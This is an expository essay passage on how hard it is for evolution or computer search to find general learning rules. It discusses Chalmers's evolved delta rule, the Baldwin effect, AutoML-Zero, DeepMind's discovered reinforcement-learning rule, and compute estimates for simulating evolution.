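The most interesting possibility is a hard step in the brain itself, which could be compatible with a simple learning algorithm. Hanson describes a hard step as a search in which a failed attempt brings success no closer. Evolution would have to search this way for a short program with no useful partial versions. It could not find a long design by luck alone, because even a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is equivalent to guessing only about 3,300 bits correctly, or some 1,660 letters of DNA. Anything much longer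 would have to be built up through useful stages. A hard step could therefore have been the discovery of a short learning rule that was hard to find, or a small change that made much older and more complicated machinery work better.

Finding such a rule by repeating evolution on computers might require simulating an enormous number of planets. Under the self-indication assumption, a rule this hard to find is very unlikely, because the assumption favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, whether the algorithm behind it is simple or complicated.

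Comparing how connections between neurons change with experience in octopuses, crows and mammals would give better evidence about the learning rule than any of these dates. If their rules were very different, several ways to learn well must have evolved, and it would be harder to argue that evolving one took extraordinary luck. If the rules were the same, researchers would still have to work out whether the three groups evolved the rule independently or inherited it from a worm that lived more than 560 million years ago.

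## Computer searches that discover learning rules

A programmer can rerun a computer search for learning rules, unlike the evolution of crows or octopuses, and count how many rules the computer tries before it finds a good one. These counts measure how hard a good rule is to find more directly than evolutionary dates do, but they depend heavily on which rules the programmer lets the computer consider.

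### Evolving the delta rule

Chalmers (1990), in *The Evolution of Learning*, evolved rules for training a simple network in which a few inputs connect directly to one output. The network receives a pattern of ones and zeros, produces an answer and then receives the correct one. The rule changes the strength of each connection using four numbers: the input's activity (a), the network's output (o), the correct answer (t) and the connection's current strength (w). Chalmers allowed the change to be any weighted sum of these numbers and their six pairwise products. A 35-bit genome specified the ten weights and an overall scale.

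Engineers already knew a good rule of this form, the delta rule. In one run, evolution found this version of it:

Δw = 4a(t − o)

Δw is the change in the connection's strength. If the correct answer is 1 and the network gives 0.3, every connection from an active input (a = 1) grows by 2.8. If the network's answer is correct, the connections don't change.

Each run began with 40 random genomes and lasted 1,000 generations. Chalmers scored every rule on about 20 tasks, starting each time with a new network with random connections, and rules that trained better networks left more copies. By the end, the best rules averaged 92 per cent over ten runs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and the version of the delta rule above scored 98. Evolution found some version of the delta rule in perhaps a fifth of all runs.

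In Chalmers's coding, about one genome in 1.5 million specifies the delta rule. One run tested 40,000 genomes, and that many random guesses would include the rule only about 3 per cent of the time. Evolution found it roughly seven times as often. But the search needed to find only about 20 bits of information, which is enough to pick one genome out of 1.5 million.

Chalmers then tried the evolved rules on ten new tasks. Rules evolved on 20 tasks scored 92.3 per cent on those tasks and 91.9 per cent on the new ones. Rules evolved on a single task scored 89.7 per cent on it but only 53 per cent on others, barely better than guessing. About ten tasks were enough to produce general rules. As with the fruit flies, general learning evolved only where selection favoured it. Chalmers suggests that a rule suited to one task is closer to an innate skill, which develops when the expected input arrives,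 than to a way of learning.

### How learning can guide evolution

Chalmers's search could improve rules gradually, because a partly correct rule already trains a network somewhat better than chance. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, chose a problem without that advantage. Their simulated animals have 20 possible brain connections, each controlled by one gene. Only one of the million or so combinations is useful, and an animal with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none, so evolution can find the right combination only by chance. Even then, the combination does not spread, because when an animal that has it mates with one that lacks it, their offspring will probably not inherit all of it.

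Hinton and Nowlan therefore gave each gene three forms. One makes the connection, one leaves it out, and the third, written "?", installs a switch that the animal sets for itself. The animal tries random settings until its network works. The table shows what happens if the animal gets 1,000 tries and all its genes other than the "?" ones are correct.

| Genes that fix a connection | Switches left to learning | Possible settings | Chance of success in 1,000 tries |
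|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 15 | 32,768 | 3% |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 62% |
| 15 | 5 | 32 | almost 100% |

Each additional correct gene now makes success more likely, so selection favors correct genes and they spread, although nothing an animal learns enters its genome. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) explains that learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless. In the simulation, evolution solved the problem with far fewer than a million animals, and never solved it without learning.

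Fixing another switch genetically brings less benefit when only a few are left to learn, because an animal can set those few quickly. Selection then hardly favours fixing them, so the brain ends up partly innate and partly learned even though its environment never changes.

Hinton and Nowlan admit that their example is extreme, and that the Baldwin effect matters only where evolution would otherwise have no smooth path. The animal also has to recognise when its network works, and that ability must evolve first. More importantly, the effect requires an existing learning mechanism, so it can't explain how the first one arose. But that mechanism can be crude, since the simulated animals learned only by random trial and error. Once it existed, it could have helped evolution reach innate priors, and perhaps better learning circuits, whose partial versions were useless before there was any learning.

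### Starting from empty programs

In Chalmers's experiment, every possible rule was a variation on one formula. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, gave evolution much more freedom by having it search through whole computer programs. Each program had one part to set up a memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the correct answers. The programs could use 65 mathematical operations, most of them familiar from high school. The researchers deliberately left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning. At each step, the computer copied the best of a random sample of programs, changed the copy at random and discarded the oldest program.

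Only about one random program in ten million did better than the standard method at fitting a simple linear formula to data, and on other easy tasks the rate was as low as one in a trillion. Even these rates were possible only because Real and colleagues fixed the length of the programs and allowed just the operations that a known solution needs. Evolutionary search was five times as efficient as random guessing on the easiest task, and its advantage grew as the tasks became harder.

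One in 10¹² corresponds to about 40 bits, far fewer than the 100 or so that all the creatures that ever lived could have found by blind guessing, on Baum's low estimate. But these programs could multiply a whole table of numbers in one instruction, and a cell doesn't start with such an instruction.

Real and colleagues then generated data with a hidden two-layer network. When they gave the evolutionary search a single task, it produced a program with the hidden network's connection strengths written into it. With 100 tasks, each based on different strengths, no fixed set of strengths could work for all of them, and the search produced a program that learned them by backpropagation. The complete program has 14 instructions. This is good evidence that an important learning rule can be short and that a search can find it, although the researchers had limited the search to operations that such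 a network uses.

They dropped these restrictions for a test in which programs had to distinguish two kinds of small photograph. The best program was right 84.1 per cent of the time, compared with 82.2 per cent for a hand-designed two-layer network. In this program, evolution had rediscovered several techniques that engineers use, such as adding noise to the input. Evolution also adapted the learning procedure to the amount of data, improving sample efficiency when the search rewarded it. With only 80 training examples, a noise technique that makes networks less likely to memorise appeared in 8 of 30 runs, but with 800 examples it appeared in none.

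### A learning rule discovered from games

By 2025, a search had produced a learning rule that could compete with the best human designs. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) summarises the work, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature*. The work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) acts, receives rewards and adjusts itself to earn more of them.

Human experts normally write the rule for these adjustments as an equation. Oh and colleagues instead used a neural network, the meta-network, which takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions and outputs targets for what the agent should have done and predicted. The meta-network's connections were random at first, so its targets were too. A large population of agents then learned from these targets, each in its own game. The researchers calculated how a small change in the meta-network would have affected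 the agents' rewards, adjusted it to increase those rewards, and repeated the process. They also let agents make predictions whose meaning nobody had defined in advance, and some of these turned out to anticipate large rewards.

The researchers tested the rule on games they had not used to discover it. Disco57, a version discovered on 57 Atari games, performed well on two other collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then used all three collections to discover a second version, Disco103, and tested it on three further games, including NetHack, a complicated dungeon game. The discovered rules beat or came close to the best existing rules across these benchmarks. They improved when the researchers used more games, or more varied and complex ones, to discover them. Chalmers had found the same with 20 small tasks, and the finding now held for a rule that engineers might use.

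Neither version is a short equation, however, because writing one down would mean listing the strengths of all the meta-network's connections. Disco103's success therefore shows that computers can find good general rules, but it doesn't support the idea that the best ones are simple. The search also differed from natural selection. Oh and colleagues could calculate which way to change every connection at once, whereas in evolution changes arise without this guidance and the helpful ones persist.

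Two studies from November 2026 tested how far such rules generalise. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) asked whether people need to design the training games, and used 16 games whose workings came from random neural networks. Agents learned better with the resulting rule than with its untrained starting version on all 26 test games. On four new random games, the rule closed 96 per cent of the gap between random play and DQN, a standard hand-designed method. On six games designed by people, it scored below DQN every time. Gaspard used less than a hundredth as much experience as Disco57 needed, so the shortfall could be due to too little training, too narrow a range of games, or both.

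In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) tested Disco103 in teams, which the games used to discover it had not included. In a short navigation task, the team's score rose, but the agent trained by Disco103 did worse than before when paired with its untrained partner, so the gain had come from the partner's improvement. In a cooking game, Disco103 worked better with unfamiliar partners than a hand-designed rule did. Disco103 evidently works beyond the games it came from, but better in some settings than in others.

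### Who chose the search space

Byrnes argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that computer searches for learning rules design much less than evolution did. People have invented every learning algorithm in wide use, and the searches, as he understands them, take one of these human-written algorithms and adjust a few settings. If he is right, a successful search mostly shows that its designers started close to a good rule.

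Byrnes also gives a reason to expect this to continue. Automated search works best for programs that are quick to run and too complicated for people to write, such as one that recognises trucks. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run and depend on a few general principles.

The table compares what the designers supplied in the three main searches.

| Search | What people supplied | What the search found |
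|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | a formula with ten terms | the weight of each term |
| Real and colleagues, backpropagation test | the operations a two-layer network needs, and the program's length | which operations to use, in what order and on which numbers |
| Oh and colleagues | agents that were already neural networks, and gradient descent for changing them | what each agent should aim at |

Byrnes's objection is strongest against Chalmers, who concedes that the formula's ability to express the delta rule was no coincidence. Chalmers adds that evolving backpropagation in the same way would need either a very complex coding or one "rigged in advance". The objection is weaker against the 2020 search, where good programs were extremely rare even after the researchers had narrowed the range of possible programs.

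Disco103 is a counterexample to Byrnes's supporting claim that no search of this kind had led to state-of-the-art results. It also has far more than a few settings. But part of his objection still holds, because Disco103 only sets the targets agents learn toward, while ordinary gradient descent, which people designed, changes their connections. Newer searches can also draw on what people have written about existing algorithms. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) describes an evolutionary search over learning rules in which a language model proposes the changes. A model trained on descriptions of existing algorithms proposes much better changes than chance would.

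These searches therefore measure how hard it is to find a learning rule once most of its parts are available. They are relevant to evolution if evolution also had useful parts by the time better learning rules appeared, but they provide little evidence about how hard it was to evolve those parts.

### The cost of repeating evolution

A search that started with fewer advantages might have to repeat much of the evolution of nervous systems. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power this would take if the simulation had to finish in a year.

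"How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?" estimates how much computing power it would take to simulate the evolution of nervous systems. It assumes that about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, each with 100,000 neurons, as many as a fruit fly has. Multiplying by ten to allow for all other animals gives 10²⁵ neurons. The paper allows for a billion years of evolution, which is longer than nervous systems have existed, so the simulation would have to run a billion times faster than life to finish in a year. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per simulated second. The most detailed models take about ten billion, while models that treat groups of neurons together might need only one to ten per neuron.

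From this they conclude that the computer would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. But their assumptions give about 10³⁴ at the low end (10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × 1 operation). The fastest supercomputer when they wrote performed 10¹⁶ operations per second.

The estimate leaves out the animals' bodies and surroundings, which would take more computation to simulate. It also assumes that evolution could produce intelligence on a single planet without extraordinary luck. But programmers could reward intelligence directly, avoid repeating mutations that always kill, and test animals on abstract problems instead of simulating whole lives. Shulman and Bostrom think this could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and say they have no good basis for choosing among these figures.

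The search for Disco103 used far less computation. Gaspard reports that it ran on 2,048 processor cores for 60 hours. Even if each core performed 10¹⁴ operations a second, a generous assumption, the total would be about 4 × 10²² operations. A year at Shulman and Bostrom's lowest rate would take 3 × 10³⁸, several quadrillion times as many. This shows that improving a learning rule can take little computation when the networks, the games and a way to calculate improvements already exist. It doesn't show how much computation a clever search could save, because Disco103 is far from a complete human-like mind.

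### One design for text, images and sound

Hand-designed learners provide more direct evidence that a general rule can be short. The transformer, a network design that engineers first used to translate text, now also handles images and sound. Engineers cut the input into pieces, such as fragments of words, small squares of a picture or short slices of a recording, and turn each piece into a list of numbers. In every layer, the network updates each list with information from the others, weighted by a measure of relevance that it learns in training. Backpropagation and gradient descent train the connections for text, images and sound. A program for all this is short compared with the knowledge stored in the trained network. Byrnes makes a similar point about GPT-3, an early large language model that learned a good deal of common sense with a simple method and a very simple goal, predicting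 the next piece of text.

The amount of training data and the structure that people still choose both limit this generality. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion word fragments, and its successors on trillions. People still decide how to split the input, how to mark the order of the pieces and how large to make the network, among other things.

Reinforcement learning has needed even more human adjustment. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* explains that moving an algorithm to a new kind of task, such as from video games to robots, takes substantial expertise and computing to find new settings. The paper introduces Dreamer, an algorithm meant to master new kinds of task without this retuning. When an algorithm does need retuning, some of its apparent generality comes from the person who does it.

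Raj argues that no efficient universal learner exists because an agent must start with "Microconcepts", pieces of information suited to its goals. The more kinds of goal it must learn to achieve, the more of this information it needs.

Raj illustrates how slowly evolution supplies this information by considering an agent that can learn in 25 years what an average person learns in that time. Suppose the agent needs 400 million bits of starting information, roughly the useful content of a human genome, and evolution adds 30 bits per generation by choosing the best of a billion agents. That would take about 13 million generations. Testing an agent takes longer as its abilities grow, from almost no time at first to 25 years at the end. At an average of 12.5 years per generation, the whole process would take about 170 million years. At the simple limit of one bit per generation, it would take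 five billion years, longer than the Earth has existed.

Raj takes the figure of 400 million bits from the genome, and notes that the smallest algorithm able to learn as well as a person could have a very different size. The example therefore does not show that a good learner needs that many bits. The principles behind the argument are also unproven hypotheses.

Transformers do not refute Raj, though. His claim covers every possible goal in a world of unlimited complexity and agents that learn without help, whereas language models learn from text that people wrote. A learner that needs trillions of examples may not count as efficient either. Transformers do show that one modest set of starting assumptions can work for several very different kinds of data. Raj may be right that no learner is efficient at everything, and a fairly short rule may still be good enough for most problems that animals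 and people face.

### Letting simulated evolution decide

In *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, Grimmer argues that the success of transformers doesn't show that human minds also depend mainly on general learning and have little innate knowledge. Engineers start a network with random connections, choose its learning rule by hand and give it enormous amounts of data. A network trained this way has to learn nearly everything, whether or not evolution would have favored that design.

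Grimmer proposes to let simulated evolution choose both the network's initial connections and its learning rule. Chalmers evolved only the rule, so his networks could not inherit any knowledge. Grimmer's measure of success is

log F = L₁ + L₂ + … + L_N

where L₁ is the logarithm of the chance of surviving the first stage of childhood, L₂ of the second, and so on. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the chances, so F is the chance of surviving the whole of childhood. A network can improve it by starting out competent or by learning quickly. Starting out competent should pay where conditions stay the same, and learning quickly where they change between generations, as in the earlier example of the orange and the pineapple.

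Grimmer also argues that evolution has had about as much language to learn from as early large language models. At 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years, a single line of descent would have heard 730 billion words, which is more than GPT-3's training text but less than that of newer models. But this comparison overstates what evolution could have learned from those words. Training adjusts a language model's connections in response to the text itself, whereas selection depends only on who survives and has children. Even at the 600 bits per generation that Hledík and colleagues' example allows, 4,000 generations would add at most 2.4 million bits, or one bit for every 300,000 words.

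The proposed test is fairer than comparing people with networks that have to learn everything from scratch, but it is not completely neutral. Programmers still have to choose the network's design and the dangers it will face, and such choices can greatly change the result. Chalmers's simulation produced something close to an innate skill when it used one task, but a general learning rule when it used 20. A simulation could therefore settle how much of the human mind is innate only if its programmers knew how varied our ancestors' environments were.
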